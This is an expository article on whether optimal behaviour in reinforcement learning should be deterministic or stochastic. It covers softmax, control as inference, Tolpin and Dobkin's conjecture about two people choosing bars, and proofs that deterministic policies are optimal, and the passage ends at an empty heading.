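# Stochastic optimal behaviour and the inference view of reinforcement learning

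## Rewards, policies and probability distributions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions over time when each outcome has a reward, a number that measures how good it is. The best way to act is usually defined as the one that earns the most reward on average. A second tradition, with roots in statistics and control theory, treats good behaviour as a probability distribution and computes it with the methods statisticians use to draw conclusions from data. The two traditions share much of their mathematics but differ on whether acting at random, in the right proportions, is ideal.

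In *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, Tolpin and Dobkin (2021) describe Alice, who goes to one bar on 55% of evenings and to another on the remaining 45%. If the first bar has the higher reward, each visit to the second looks like a small mistake that an ideal Alice, free of error and indecision, would not make. But perhaps she prefers a loud crowd on some evenings and a quiet corner with a book on others, in roughly those proportions, and would be worse off if she never went to the second bar again.

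### The standard problem

A problem of this kind is usually stated as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists its five parts. The first two are a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. A transition rule P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for that step. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward one step later count γ times as much as the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. If Alice's third night running at the same bar is duller than her first, the state must record where she has been.

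A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. It is deterministic if it always gives the same action in a given state and stochastic otherwise, so "always the first bar" is deterministic and Alice's habit is stochastic. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards from some moment on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. The expected return is its average over the randomness of the environment and the policy. In standard reinforcement learning, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any starting state.

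Rawat's running example is a machine that is either good or worn, with an owner who can keep it or replace it. Keeping a good machine earns 1 and wears it out half the time. Keeping a worn one earns 0.2 and leaves it worn. Replacement costs 0.5 and always leads to a good machine. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one, despite the immediate loss. Starting from a worn machine, this policy has an expected return of 4.31, compared with 2.00 for never replacing. Tossing a coin to decide whenever the machine is worn gives about 3.68.

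Mixing a better action with a worse one gives a result between the two. More generally, a theorem states that any finite Markov decision process has at least one deterministic optimal policy (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The theorem assumes that the agent observes the state.

Alice's problem is a Markov decision process with one state and two actions. Suppose the first bar is worth 0.2 and the second 0. Going to the first bar every night then earns 0.2 an evening, while her actual habit earns 0.11. Under the standard theory, the answer to the opening question is therefore yes, unless the two bars have exactly equal rewards. The words "at least one" allow for this exception, in which every policy is optimal, including hers. But the rewards then give no reason to go to the first bar on 55% of evenings rather than on 90%, or never.

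### The softmax rule and its temperature

To get 55/45 out of unequal rewards one needs a different way of turning rewards into choices. The softmax rule, also known as the Boltzmann distribution, chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a number called the temperature, T:

P(a) = exp(r(a)/T) ÷ [the sum of exp(r(b)/T) over all options b]

With two options the denominators cancel when one divides one probability by the other, which leaves P(first)/P(second) = exp((r₁ − r₂)/T). Taking logarithms gives the reward gap that corresponds to any pair of frequencies:

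r₁ − r₂ = T × ln(P(first)/P(second))

At temperature 1, the rewards of Alice's two options differ by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Her choice probabilities depend only on this difference, so rewards of 0.2 and 0 are equivalent to 5.10 and 4.90, a pair that Murphy tabulates with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45.

With the gap still at 0.20, Alice chooses the first bar more often as the temperature falls. She goes there on 60% of evenings at temperature 0.5, 88% at 0.1 and 98% at 0.05. At 0.01 she visits the second bar about once in half a billion evenings. In the limit of zero temperature, a softmax chooser always picks the better option, however small the gap, and so becomes the reward maximiser of the standard theory. An exact tie is again the exception, since it gives 50/50 at every temperature. As the temperature rises, her preference fades, and at temperature 10 she goes to the first bar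 on 50.5% of evenings.

Dividing the temperature by ten has the same effect as multiplying every reward by ten. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) uses this equivalence to recover ordinary reinforcement learning from a probabilistic model by letting the rewards grow infinitely large. The equivalence also limits what an observer can learn from Alice. The frequencies of her choices fit a reward gap of 0.2 at temperature 1 and a gap of 2 at temperature 10 equally well, so an observer cannot tell from them alone whether she barely prefers the first bar or strongly prefers it and chooses carelessly.

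Rewards are practical here because they can be added together. Tolpin and Dobkin give Alice a friend, Bob, who goes to the first bar with probability 0.55, and add a reward for meeting him. If that reward is 1, the expected reward rises by 0.55 at the first bar and 0.45 at the second, so the gap widens from 0.20 to 0.30 and a softmax Alice goes to the first bar 57% of the time. If she would rather avoid him and the reward is −3, the gap becomes −0.10 and she goes there about 48% of the time. A reward maximiser switches abruptly instead, going to the first bar every night until the reward for meeting Bob drops below about −2, and then to the second every night.

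People give different reasons for using softmax to choose actions. Murphy introduces it as a method of exploration, in which an agent that does not yet know the rewards keeps trying the actions that look promising. Tolpin and Dobkin note that it is also commonly used to model "approximately optimal" agents, who aim for the best option and sometimes miss, and they ask what optimal behaviour these agents are approximating. If Alice's choices vary because she makes errors, the optimal behaviour is to choose at temperature zero. But if she wants her evenings divided 55/45, lowering the temperature takes her further from that split.

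### Priors, posteriors and modes

A prior is a distribution before some piece of evidence comes in, and a posterior is the distribution after it. Let Alice and Bob each go to the first bar on 55% of evenings, independently, and let a friend hear that the two ran into each other last night. The prior probability that Alice was at the first bar is 0.55. The posterior is

(0.55 × 0.55) ÷ (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45) ≈ 0.60.

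That is the same 60% that Alice reached when the temperature fell to 0.5. The two match because the news multiplies the odds on the first bar by 0.55/0.45 a second time, which adds another 0.20 to the log odds, just as doubling the reward gap would. Evidence shifts a probability the same way reward does under the softmax rule. Control as inference, which computes behaviour by conditioning a probabilistic model on success, relies on this correspondence.

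The posterior is easy to misuse. Tolpin and Dobkin use this calculation to illustrate a mistake in earlier work, which treated the posterior as advice for an Alice who wants to meet Bob. If meeting him is all she cares about, she should go to the first bar every time, where she will find him on 55% of evenings. If she follows the 60/40 posterior, she will meet him on only 51%. The posterior correctly describes the evenings on which they met, when Bob's choice was already fixed, but Alice has to decide before she knows where he will be.

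The mode of a distribution is its most probable point, and finding the mode of a posterior is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference. With 60% on the first bar and 40% on the second, the mode is the first bar. It would be the same at 51/49 or 99/1, so keeping only the mode loses the proportions.

When there is more than one unknown, a statement that some procedure "finds the mode" is incomplete unless it specifies which variables the procedure maximises over and which it sums out. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) distinguish MAP inference, which looks for the most probable combination of values for all the variables, from marginal MAP, which looks for the most probable values of some variables after summing over the others. The two can disagree. If 30% of Alice's evenings are loud ones at the first bar, 25% are quiet ones at the first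 bar, 5% are loud ones at the second and 40% are quiet ones at the second, then the most probable combination is a quiet evening at the second bar. But after summing over the noise level, the most probable bar is the first, with 55%. In decision problems, the natural variables to sum out are those settled by chance, such as the weather or the movements of other people.

### Entropy and KL divergence

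Two more quantities measure what the mode leaves out. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign changed. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and with two options its maximum is 0.693, at 50/50. Alice's 55/45 split has an entropy of 0.688, just below that maximum, while the 88/12 split at temperature 0.1 has 0.36.

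KL divergence measures how far one distribution, q, is from another, p. It is the sum over all options of q × ln(q/p), and it is zero only when the two are equal. Alice's habit is 0.005 away from a fair coin. "Always the first bar" is ln(1/0.55), or 0.60, away from her habit. The order matters. The divergence of her habit from "always the first bar" is infinite, because she chooses the other bar 45% of the time and that policy gives it zero probability.

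Alice's 55/45 habit is optimal under the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which is expected reward plus entropy multiplied by the temperature. At temperature 1, with a reward gap of 0.20, her habit scores 0.799, higher than any other policy. Always choosing the first bar scores 0.201, and tossing a fair coin scores 0.793. Murphy derives the general result that the softmax rule maximises this objective. The habit is wasteful if the objective is expected reward alone, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either objective.

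### Four views of random behaviour

Tolpin and Dobkin conjectured in 2021 that preferences are distributions and that rewards encode them only indirectly. On the standard view, the best behaviour is deterministic, and randomness is either error or a temporary aid to learning. For Levine and others who work on control as inference, optimal behaviour is the distribution obtained by conditioning on success, and recent algorithms such as the one in *FLAG* (2026) still start from that idea. Another view is that randomness expresses uncertainty about what is best, so an agent should vary its actions while it does not know which to prefer. Murphy points out that the inference methods must be extended to handle this kind of uncertainty.

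The views differ on whether maximising reward finds the mode of a distribution over behaviours and, if so, which distribution. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues showed that planning in a random environment is not exactly equivalent to either MAP or marginal MAP inference. The views also differ on whether a random choice can ever be strictly better than every fixed one, for instance when the agent cannot see the full state or faces an opponent, and on what a single reward function would leave out of preferences like Alice's. The dispute matters in current practice for language models, which generate text one word or word fragment at a time, because their developers can train them to maximise a reward or to match a target distribution of outputs.

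## The view that preferences are distributions and rewards only encode them

The online textbook chapter *social cognition* describes a softmax agent, Sally, who wants a cookie from a vending machine. One button delivers a cookie 90% of the time and the other 10%. The model conditions on Sally getting a cookie and infers which button she pressed, so she presses the better one 90% of the time. The chapter calls this "soft-max optimal" rather than optimal. A fully optimal Sally would press the better button every time.

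Tolpin and Dobkin ask what the corresponding optimum would be for Bob's breakfast. Bob has scrambled eggs on about 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest. He has plenty of both, and their prices don't matter to him. If his habit is only approximately optimal, the optimum must be eggs every day, and they think he "would most probably be less happy about his diet". Faulting Bob for sometimes eating porridge is also circular. The only evidence for a reward gap between eggs and porridge is the 60/40 split itself, which the softmax rule at temperature 1 turns into a gap of 0.41. The modeller infers the rewards from Bob's mixed choices, then uses those rewards to criticise the same choices.

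Tolpin and Dobkin reject the solution of declaring the softmax rule itself optimal, because it would make softmax a law of nature and leave the rewards hidden, observable only through the choices they are supposed to explain. They prefer to start from the probabilities. The preference about breakfast, taken alone, is then simply the 60/40 distribution. More work is needed when a person has two preferences that affect the same decision, as Alice does when she likes one bar slightly better and also wants to see Bob.

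### Conditioning on a meeting that has not happened

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who devised the meeting game, handled the second preference by conditioning on its being fulfilled. Models of this kind use the 60/40 posterior, which describes the evenings when the two did meet, to guide where Alice should go. If Alice and Bob each reason this way about the other, every further round multiplies the odds on the first bar by 55/45. The probability reaches 65% after two rounds and 90% after ten, so the two appear to be reaching agreement by reasoning.

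Tolpin and Dobkin's objection holds for any number of rounds, since an Alice who wants only to meet Bob does best by always going to the first bar. Corpora Lab's *Reasoning about Reasoning* works through a version with cafés in which Bob considers Alice's reasoning only one time in five. Alice picks the favoured café with probability 0.61, and the two meet 51.4% of the time. They would have met 50.5% of the time if neither had considered the other. If Alice had always gone to the favoured café, she would have met the same Bob 56% of the time.

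Tolpin and Dobkin connect the mistake to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take a closed box alone or also take an open box that holds a small sum. A reliable predictor has already put a fortune in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A player who leaves the small sum behind is inferring the contents, which are already settled, from a choice not yet made. Alice's model involves a similar inference, since in it she picks a bar as though Bob would turn out to be there.

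The comparison is loose, and they do not develop it. In Newcomb's problem the choice is evidence about the box, and philosophers disagree about whether to act on that evidence, whereas Alice's choice is no evidence about Bob's. Even someone who treats their own choices as evidence would always go to the first bar, because the chance of a meeting given the first bar is 55%, compared with 45% given the second. The faulty model instead uses the chance of the first bar given a meeting.

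The same error can also produce an expected reward that no policy could achieve. Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate (2018), in *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs*, modelled a chaser and a runner who plan routes while imagining each other's plans. By Tolpin and Dobkin's account, they saved computation by conditioning each level of reasoning on a single sampled guess about the other person. In Tolpin and Dobkin's version of the problem, Alice likes both bars equally and gets a reward of 1 for avoiding Bob. Her best policy is always to go to the second bar, for an expected reward of 0.55. Under the single-guess method, she goes there only 55% of the time and her expected reward is calculated as 1, because in each imagined evening she already knows where Bob is and goes to the other bar. On real evenings, that policy would have an expected reward of 0.505.

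### A preference as a choice under clairvoyance

Tolpin and Dobkin argue that the earlier model not only confuses the future with the present but also represents Alice's wishes inconsistently. Her taste in bars is a probability, while her wish to meet Bob is an absolute condition. They want both to be probabilities, so they need to decide what event the second one describes. It can't be the event that the two actually meet, because that also depends on Bob.

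They represent Alice's preference for meeting Bob as the probability m that she would go to his bar if she knew his plans and otherwise had no preference between the bars. They call her choice in this situation a choice under clairvoyance. If m is 0.9, she is keen to meet him. If it is 0.5, she does not care, and if it is 0.1, she avoids him.

The model then draws Alice's bar from her 55/45 habit and draws Bob's location so that it matches hers with probability m. The second draw stands for what Alice anticipates when she picks a bar. Tolpin and Dobkin admit that this construction is "superficially confusing", since Alice's wishes don't affect where Bob goes. Bayes's rule shows why it works. If m = 0.9 and Alice learns that Bob is heading for the first bar, the odds that she goes there are 55/45 × 0.9/0.1, or 11 to 1, so she follows him 92% of the time. If he is heading for the second bar,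 she follows him 88% of the time. If she liked both bars equally, she would follow him exactly 90% of the time in either case, as the definition requires.

### Conditioning on a distribution

Alice, however, knows only that Bob goes to the first bar with some probability, and ordinary conditioning needs a definite value. *Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Conditioning* (Tolpin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) had provided a tool for conditioning on a distribution instead. One of its motivating examples is a hospital that, to protect patients' privacy, publishes how common each symptom is but not which patients had which combination.

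They introduce the idea with something like a coin. If a coin lands heads with unknown probability x, the probability of a particular sequence with k heads in n tosses is xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Scaled down to a single toss, this becomes x^θ × (1 − x)^(1−θ), where θ is the fraction of heads. One can read the result as the likelihood of a single observation that is partly heads and partly tails. The general rule for an observed distribution D, which gives each value y the probability q(y), is

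p(y ~ D | x) = exp( the sum over y of q(y) × ln p(y | x) )

with an integral in place of the sum when y is continuous. This is a geometric average of the ordinary likelihoods, weighted by how often each value occurs. If D puts all its probability on one value, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

Tolpin and colleagues explain why they use the geometric rule instead of a plain weighted average, which looks like the more natural choice. Under the geometric rule, the best-supported x is the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from D, so a 55/45 distribution of heads and tails gives most support to a coin with x = 0.55. The plain average, 0.55x + 0.45(1 − x), increases with x, so it gives most support to a coin that always lands heads. They also distinguish their rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's "soft evidence", in which someone has observed one definite value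 but is unsure which. In stochastic conditioning, the observation is the distribution itself, which is known with certainty.

### Rewards as log-odds

Let p be the probability that expresses Alice's taste for the first bar, and b the probability that Bob goes there. Conditioning her model on Bob's distribution gives each bar a weight, and the logarithms of the two weights are

first bar: ln p + b ln m + (1 − b) ln(1 − m)

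second bar: ln(1 − p) + b ln(1 − m) + (1 − b) ln m

Subtracting the second from the first gives Alice's log-odds of going to the first bar:

ln(p/(1 − p)) + (2b − 1) × ln(m/(1 − m))

A softmax Alice with rewards r₁ and r₂ for the bars and r for meeting Bob has log-odds of the same form, (r₁ − r₂) + (2b − 1)r at temperature 1. The two expressions agree for every b if the reward gap between the bars is ln(p/(1 − p)) and the reward for a meeting is ln(m/(1 − m)). Each reward is therefore the log-odds of a preference. Tolpin and Dobkin conclude that one can state and solve the whole problem without mentioning rewards.

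With p = 0.55, m = 0.9 and b = 0.55, Alice's taste in bars contributes 0.20. Her wish to meet Bob has a value of 2.20, but only a tenth of it counts because his habits barely favour either bar. The total is 0.20 + 0.10 × 2.20 = 0.42, so she goes to the first bar with probability 0.60. If she instead maximised the same rewards, she would go there every night.

That 0.60 is close to the faulty model's figure only by coincidence. The faulty model cannot represent how much Alice wants the meeting, whereas here her probability of choosing the first bar rises to 0.66 at m = 0.99 and approaches 1 as m does. Tolpin and Dobkin's verdict that she "must always choose the first bar" thus holds in their own model only if her wish to meet Bob is absolute. At m = 0.9 she meets him on 51% of evenings, no more often than the Alice whose deliberation they called irrational. They can defend the new Alice's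 choices because she also has a use for the second bar. But her 0.9 includes a readiness to pass up one meeting in ten even when she knows where Bob is and likes both bars equally, and calling that readiness optimal requires an argument beyond the algebra.

### When both of them reason

If Bob has the same preferences and thinks about Alice in the same way, her estimate of b should change. Tolpin and Dobkin feed each person's new probability into the other's calculation and repeat. Alice's chance of going to the first bar climbs from 0.55 to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.71 in the first three rounds and levels off at 0.85. The table gives the results for several strengths of the wish to meet, keeping the preference between bars at 55/45.

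| Wish to meet (m) | Reward for meeting | First bar, after one round | First bar, in the limit | Evenings they meet, in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 50.5% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 98% |

Mutual reasoning helps greatly once the wish to meet is strong, although two reward maximisers with these preferences would both go to the first bar every night and always meet. The recursion can also overcome a difference in taste. In another of Tolpin and Dobkin's experiments, Alice strongly prefers the first bar (probability 0.75), Bob slightly prefers the second (probability 0.45 for the first), and both have m = 0.75. After enough rounds, Bob goes to the first bar on 61% of evenings and Alice on 79%.

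When one chases and the other flees, whether the probabilities settle depends on how strong the feelings are. With mild feelings (m = 0.75 for Bob and 0.25 for Alice), they settle at about 0.56 for him and 0.52 for her. With strong feelings (0.9 and 0.1), they never settle. Alice's probability of choosing the first bar is 0.44 after two rounds, 0.57 after four, 0.41 after six and 0.60 after eight, and the swings widen until they run between about 0.25 and 0.75. Tolpin and Dobkin describe the pair as overthinking and acting on impulse.

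Two people who avoid each other run into the same trouble. Tolpin and Dobkin report that when the aversion is mild (m = 0.25 for both), the two return to their ordinary habits, though the recursion settles at 0.53, slightly below the original 0.55. At m = 0.05, both swing together from one bar to the other with every round. After ten rounds, each goes to the first bar with probability 0.92, so they meet on 85% of evenings. If each tossed a coin instead, they would meet on 50%. Tolpin and Dobkin allow that one may call this an anomaly of the algorithm, but they also offer the reading that rational behaviour need not be stable for every combination of preferences. The first reading seems more natural, since tossing coins would serve both people better.

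The model can also infer preferences from choices. Alice sees Bob choose the same bar three times in a row and infers how much he wants to meet her. Tolpin and Dobkin drew 100 pairs of values for his log-odds of wanting to meet, with the first value in each pair inferred from three visits to the first bar and the second from three visits to the second bar. The first value was higher in 96 pairs. They conclude that three visits to the first bar should make Alice very confident that Bob wants to see her, and three to the second should convince her that he is avoiding her.

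But the count of 96 compares the two histories and is not the probability that Bob wants to meet Alice given either one. The evidence that he does can be much weaker. If Bob thinks only one round ahead and has the usual 55/45 tastes, three visits to the first bar favour an eager Bob (m = 0.9) over an avoiding one (m = 0.1) by less than 2 to 1. Alice's confidence must therefore come largely from how deeply she assumes Bob reasons, or how extreme she allows his wishes to be.

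### A boat and the wind

To move from single evenings to longer tasks, Tolpin and Dobkin rewrite the Markov decision process as an interaction between two agents. The second agent is the environment, which neither helps nor hinders the first. Instead of a reward function, the first agent has, for each state, a distribution over the states it would like to reach next. They also remove the discount factor from the definition of the agent's goals. Discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the task with probability 1 − γ at each step, and they see no reason why every task should have the resulting distribution of lengths.

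They test the method on the sailing problem, a standard planning exercise. A boat must cross a square lake from one corner to the opposite one, moving at each step to one of eight neighbouring squares. A step carries a penalty of 1 with the wind directly behind, and 2, 3 or 4 as the course turns closer to the wind. The boat cannot sail straight into the wind. Moving the sail to the other side adds a penalty of 4. The wind keeps its direction with probability 0.4 and otherwise shifts to one of the two adjacent directions. The boat has the role of Alice and the wind has the role of Bob.

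The boat's stochastic policy has one adjustable number, which sets how strongly it favours steps towards the goal. The boat can wait for a better wind when the number is small, but hurries regardless of the cost when it is large. Tolpin and Dobkin infer a distribution for this number by giving each route a probability that falls exponentially with its cost. They then compare the boat's average crossing cost with the lowest average that any policy can achieve and with the average for a greedy boat, which always takes the step that most reduces its distance to the goal.

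| Side of the lake, in squares | Inferred policy | Greedy policy | Cost-minimising policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 105 | 107 | 103 |
| 50 | 209 | 215 | 206 |
| 100 | 413 | 430 | 406 |

The inferred policy comes within 2% of the minimum on all three lakes, which is good for a rule with one adjustable number. The experiment is weak evidence about optimality, because it starts with costs and converts them into probabilities, the reverse of the order that Tolpin and Dobkin recommend. It also scores the result by average cost, which the standard policy minimises by definition. An earlier version of the experiment, by Tolpin and colleagues, included an explicit temperature, and lowering it moved the boat's costs closer to the minimum. Unlike Bob, who wants varied breakfasts, the sailor has no reason in this problem to want varied crossings.

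### The conjecture

Having derived rewards from probabilities in the story of the two bars, Tolpin and Dobkin generalise in what they label Conjecture 1, which makes three claims:

1. Preferences in general are "naturally probabilistic", and the proper way to state them is as "probabilities of choices under clairvoyance".
2. A deterministic specification of preferences, through rewards, is "an indirect way to encode probabilistic preferences".
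3. Algorithms that search for a policy by maximising reward are "in fact maximum a posteriori approximations of the distributions of optimal behaviors", and these distributions are "inherently stochastic".

On this view, "optimal" refers to the peak of the distribution in the standard theory, but to the whole distribution in Tolpin and Dobkin's. For them, a method that returns only the peak is an approximation, which is tolerable when the distribution is narrow and can be arbitrarily bad when it is wide. Always serving Bob eggs, his most probable breakfast, is wrong on about two mornings in five.

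The claim about the peak holds for Alice's single decision. Her distribution is 60/40, and a reward maximiser would go to the first bar, which is the mode. For longer tasks, Tolpin and Dobkin are more specific than the conjecture. They write that a reward-maximising policy corresponds to the marginal MAP trajectories, the most probable courses of action after summing over what the other agent or the environment does. That claim needs a separate test when the environment is random.

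An obvious objection is that some rewards are given, like points in a game or money in trade. Tolpin and Dobkin reply that people invented these rewards too, because probabilistic preferences are hard to grasp, and that settings where maximisation is the best strategy are "mere edge cases". They do not restate any game or trade in probabilities. A merchant offered 5 coins or 4 for the same goods has no evident wish to accept the lower offer on some fixed share of days. Tolpin and Dobkin could describe the merchant's preference as a 100/0 distribution, but its log-odds are infinite, so no finite pair of rewards could encode it under their formula. The description would also leave out the actual prices.

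### Difficulties inside the account

Clairvoyant probabilities are hard to obtain. m is defined by what Alice would do if she knew Bob's plans and had no preference between the bars, and no actual evening meets both conditions. An observer could get around the second condition by watching her on evenings when Bob has told her where he is going. If she follows him to the first bar 92% of the time and to the second 88%, the model gives p = 0.55 and m = 0.9. But this assumes that the log-odds of her two preferences add, which is part of what the observer would want to test.

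Strong preferences are also the hardest to measure. An Alice with m = 0.9 and no preference between bars has a 35% chance of following Bob on all ten of ten informed evenings, so a perfect record would hardly distinguish her from an Alice with m = 0.99. Yet the reward for meeting is more than twice as large at m = 0.99. When both people reason about each other, they miss each other on a quarter of evenings at m = 0.9 and on one in fifty at m = 0.99.

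Tolpin and Dobkin set out to avoid treating softmax as a law of nature, but their derivation still produces a softmax rule, with the temperature fixed at 1. Fixing the temperature gives a reward of 0.20 a definite meaning, a 55/45 preference, whereas before it was indistinguishable from a reward of 2 at temperature 10. Yet their Alice and a softmax Alice with rewards of 0.20 and 2.20 make identical choices in every situation the model covers, so no record of her evenings could favour one description over the other.

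The formula also depends on the rule for conditioning on a distribution. That rule averages logarithms, which makes the log-odds of a preference behave exactly like an expected reward. With a plain average instead, Alice would go to the first bar with probability 0.59 rather than 0.60, and the correspondence with expected reward would disappear. Jeffrey's soft evidence would give 0.56, which is how often a truly clairvoyant Alice would go there. Tolpin and colleagues have good statistical reasons for averaging logarithms, but those reasons concern learning from data and do not settle how a person ought to act on a forecast.

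The conjecture has not been proved. Tolpin and Dobkin say they show that rewards are derived from preferences rather than the reverse. Their algebra shows only that the two are interchangeable in this family of problems, since log-odds can be turned into probabilities as easily as probabilities into log-odds. Their claim that preferences come first depends on the bar and breakfast examples, where the person very plausibly wants variety. But something the model leaves out, such as a mood or a memory of yesterday's meal, could also explain the choices in those examples.

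Tolpin's later paper, *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026), instead attributes variation in behaviour to uncertainty about which policy the agent prefers. It keeps expected return as the objective and puts a distribution over deterministic policies.

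## The view that the best behaviour is deterministic

Tolpin and Dobkin accept the theorem that their conjecture seems to contradict. They call it "well-known and easy to prove" that rational agents choose deterministically if "rational" means maximising expected utility, but they reject that definition of rationality. The proof is short, and the facts it relies on also explain when it fails.

### Why a mixture never beats its best ingredient

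The philosopher Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, considers a driver who approaches a stop sign at an empty intersection and wonders whether to toss a coin. Suppose stopping costs 1.1 in time, fuel and wear. A patrol officer is watching with probability 0.1 and would issue a ticket costing 20, so driving through has an expected cost of 2. A driver who skips the stop with probability q has an expected cost of 1.1(1 − q) + 2q, or 1.1 + 0.9q. This is linear in q and lowest at q = 0, where the driver always stops.

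The same holds for any number of actions. Let p(s) be the probability that the world is in state s, U(a, s) the utility of action a in that state, and δ(a) the probability that the agent takes action a.

1. The expected utility of a single action, EU(a), is the sum over s of p(s) × U(a, s).
2. The expected utility of the mixture is the sum over s and a of p(s) × δ(a) × U(a, s). Adding up over s first turns this into the sum over a of δ(a) × EU(a).
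3. That is a weighted average of the single actions' expected utilities, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. It equals the largest only if every action in the mixture ties for best.

Icard states the argument in terms of convexity. A way of valuing mixtures is convex if a blend of two mixtures is never worth more than the average of their values, weighted as in the blend. Expected utility meets this condition with equality, so anyone who argues that randomising is strictly better needs a non-convex way of valuing mixtures. The entropy bonus of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning provides one, and a theory that drops the independence axiom of expected utility can also provide one.

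Less obviously, the proof also requires that the probabilities p(s) stay the same whatever mixture the agent chooses, and that an action have the same utility whether the agent picked it outright or by tossing a coin.

### From one decision to many

In a task with many steps, the expected return is no longer linear in the mixing probability. If Rawat's machine starts out worn, an owner who tosses a coin to decide whether to replace it earns 3.68, well above 3.16, the midpoint between the returns from always replacing and never replacing. A mixture could therefore conceivably earn more than either of the two policies it mixes.

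To rule this out, one describes a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, define the discounted occupancy measure as

ω(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [the sum over t of γᵗ × P(state s and action a at time t)]

These numbers add up to 1, and early visits count for more than late ones. The expected return is the sum of ω(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. It is linear in ω but not in the policy's probabilities. The table gives the occupancies for the machine, leaving aside the option of replacing a good machine.

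| When the machine is worn | Good, keep | Worn, keep | Worn, replace | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always replace | 0.62 | 0 | 0.38 | 4.31 |
| Toss a coin | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 3.68 |
| Never replace | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

The middle row is a weighted average of the other two, with 72.5% on "always replace" and 27.5% on "never replace". Applying the same weights to 4.31 and 2.00 gives 3.68. The coin-tossing owner does better than the midpoint because one replacement leads to several periods with a good machine, but the result still lies between those of the two fixed policies.

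Not every set of occupancies is possible. The weight on a state must equal the weight it has at the start plus the weight that flows in from other states:

[the sum over a of ω(s, a)] = (1 − γ) × P(start in s) + γ × [the sum over s′ and a′ of ω(s′, a′) × P(s | s′, a′)]

Each state has one such linear equation, and no occupancy can be negative. These conditions define a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, though it may equal that maximum along a whole edge or face.

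The corners are the deterministic policies. A corner of a region defined in this way has no more non-zero entries than there are equations, and here there is one equation per state. Every state that the agent visits needs at least one non-zero entry, because the agent must act there. So at a corner, the agent takes exactly one action in each state it visits.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains another proof that a deterministic policy is a corner. If the policy's occupancies were a blend of two others, both would have to be zero for every action the policy never takes, so both would come from the same choices and be identical. To show the converse, that every corner is deterministic, the paper assumes that a deterministic optimum exists, so this half of its proof cannot be used to establish the theorem, though the counting argument can.

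The result also holds without discounting. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove it for long-run average cost, assuming that every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. They also show that neighbouring corners differ in the action for just one state, and that randomising in that state alone traces the edge between them. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) gives the corresponding result for tasks of fixed length. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) adds that a single deterministic policy can be optimal for all starting conditions.

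### Noise as a sign of a mistake

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, turns the theorem into advice for algorithm designers. If adding noise improves an algorithm, they should suspect that the original was doing something stupid or that the noisy version has a hidden disadvantage. The physicist E. T. Jaynes similarly held that every randomised method has a better non-random alternative that takes more thought.

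Yudkowsky tests the advice on a case where a mathematical proof seems to favour noise. An algorithm predicts yes or no using the predictions of n experts, who start with equal weight. It picks the answer with more weight behind it, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ n) mistakes. A randomised version predicts yes with a probability equal to yes's share of the total weight, and its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes ten mistakes, randomising lowers the limit from about 34 mistakes to about 19 expected mistakes.

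Both limits, however, describe the worst possible data. The original algorithm does worst when slightly more than half the weight is always on the wrong answer. Randomising helps because whoever picks the data is not allowed to see the random numbers. An adversary who could see them could make the randomised version fail too, and the better limit would no longer hold. Yudkowsky expects the original to do better on ordinary data. If three-quarters of the weight is on yes, and yes is correct three times in four, the original is right 75% of the time and the randomised version 62.5%. A reader who simulated independent experts found that the randomised version did worse on average.

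The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments with a different problem. Exactly a quarter of the digits in a string are 1s, and they are either all in the left half or all in the right half. The task is to find out which half by inspecting as few digits as possible. For any fixed order of inspection, some string of 1,000 digits requires 251 looks. Inspecting digits at random takes about four looks on average, whatever the string.

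Aaronson agreed that if the strings come from a known distribution, some fixed order does at least as well on average as a random one, by the same convexity argument. The two differ over whether a designer should commit to a distribution. Yudkowsky argues that a worst-case guarantee assumes an adversary who can read everything in the designer's mind except the random digits. Aaronson does not think the world is such an adversary, but he does not want to assume he knows what it will supply.

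Bad cases occur even without an adversary. An already sorted list is the worst input for a simple version of the sorting method quicksort, and such lists are common. A designer who knows this can choose a better fixed rule, as Yudkowsky would advise. Randomising protects designers who don't know it, by giving them a guarantee that doesn't depend on a probability distribution over inputs. The theorem about expected utility does not address guarantees of this kind.

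### An opponent who reads the strategy

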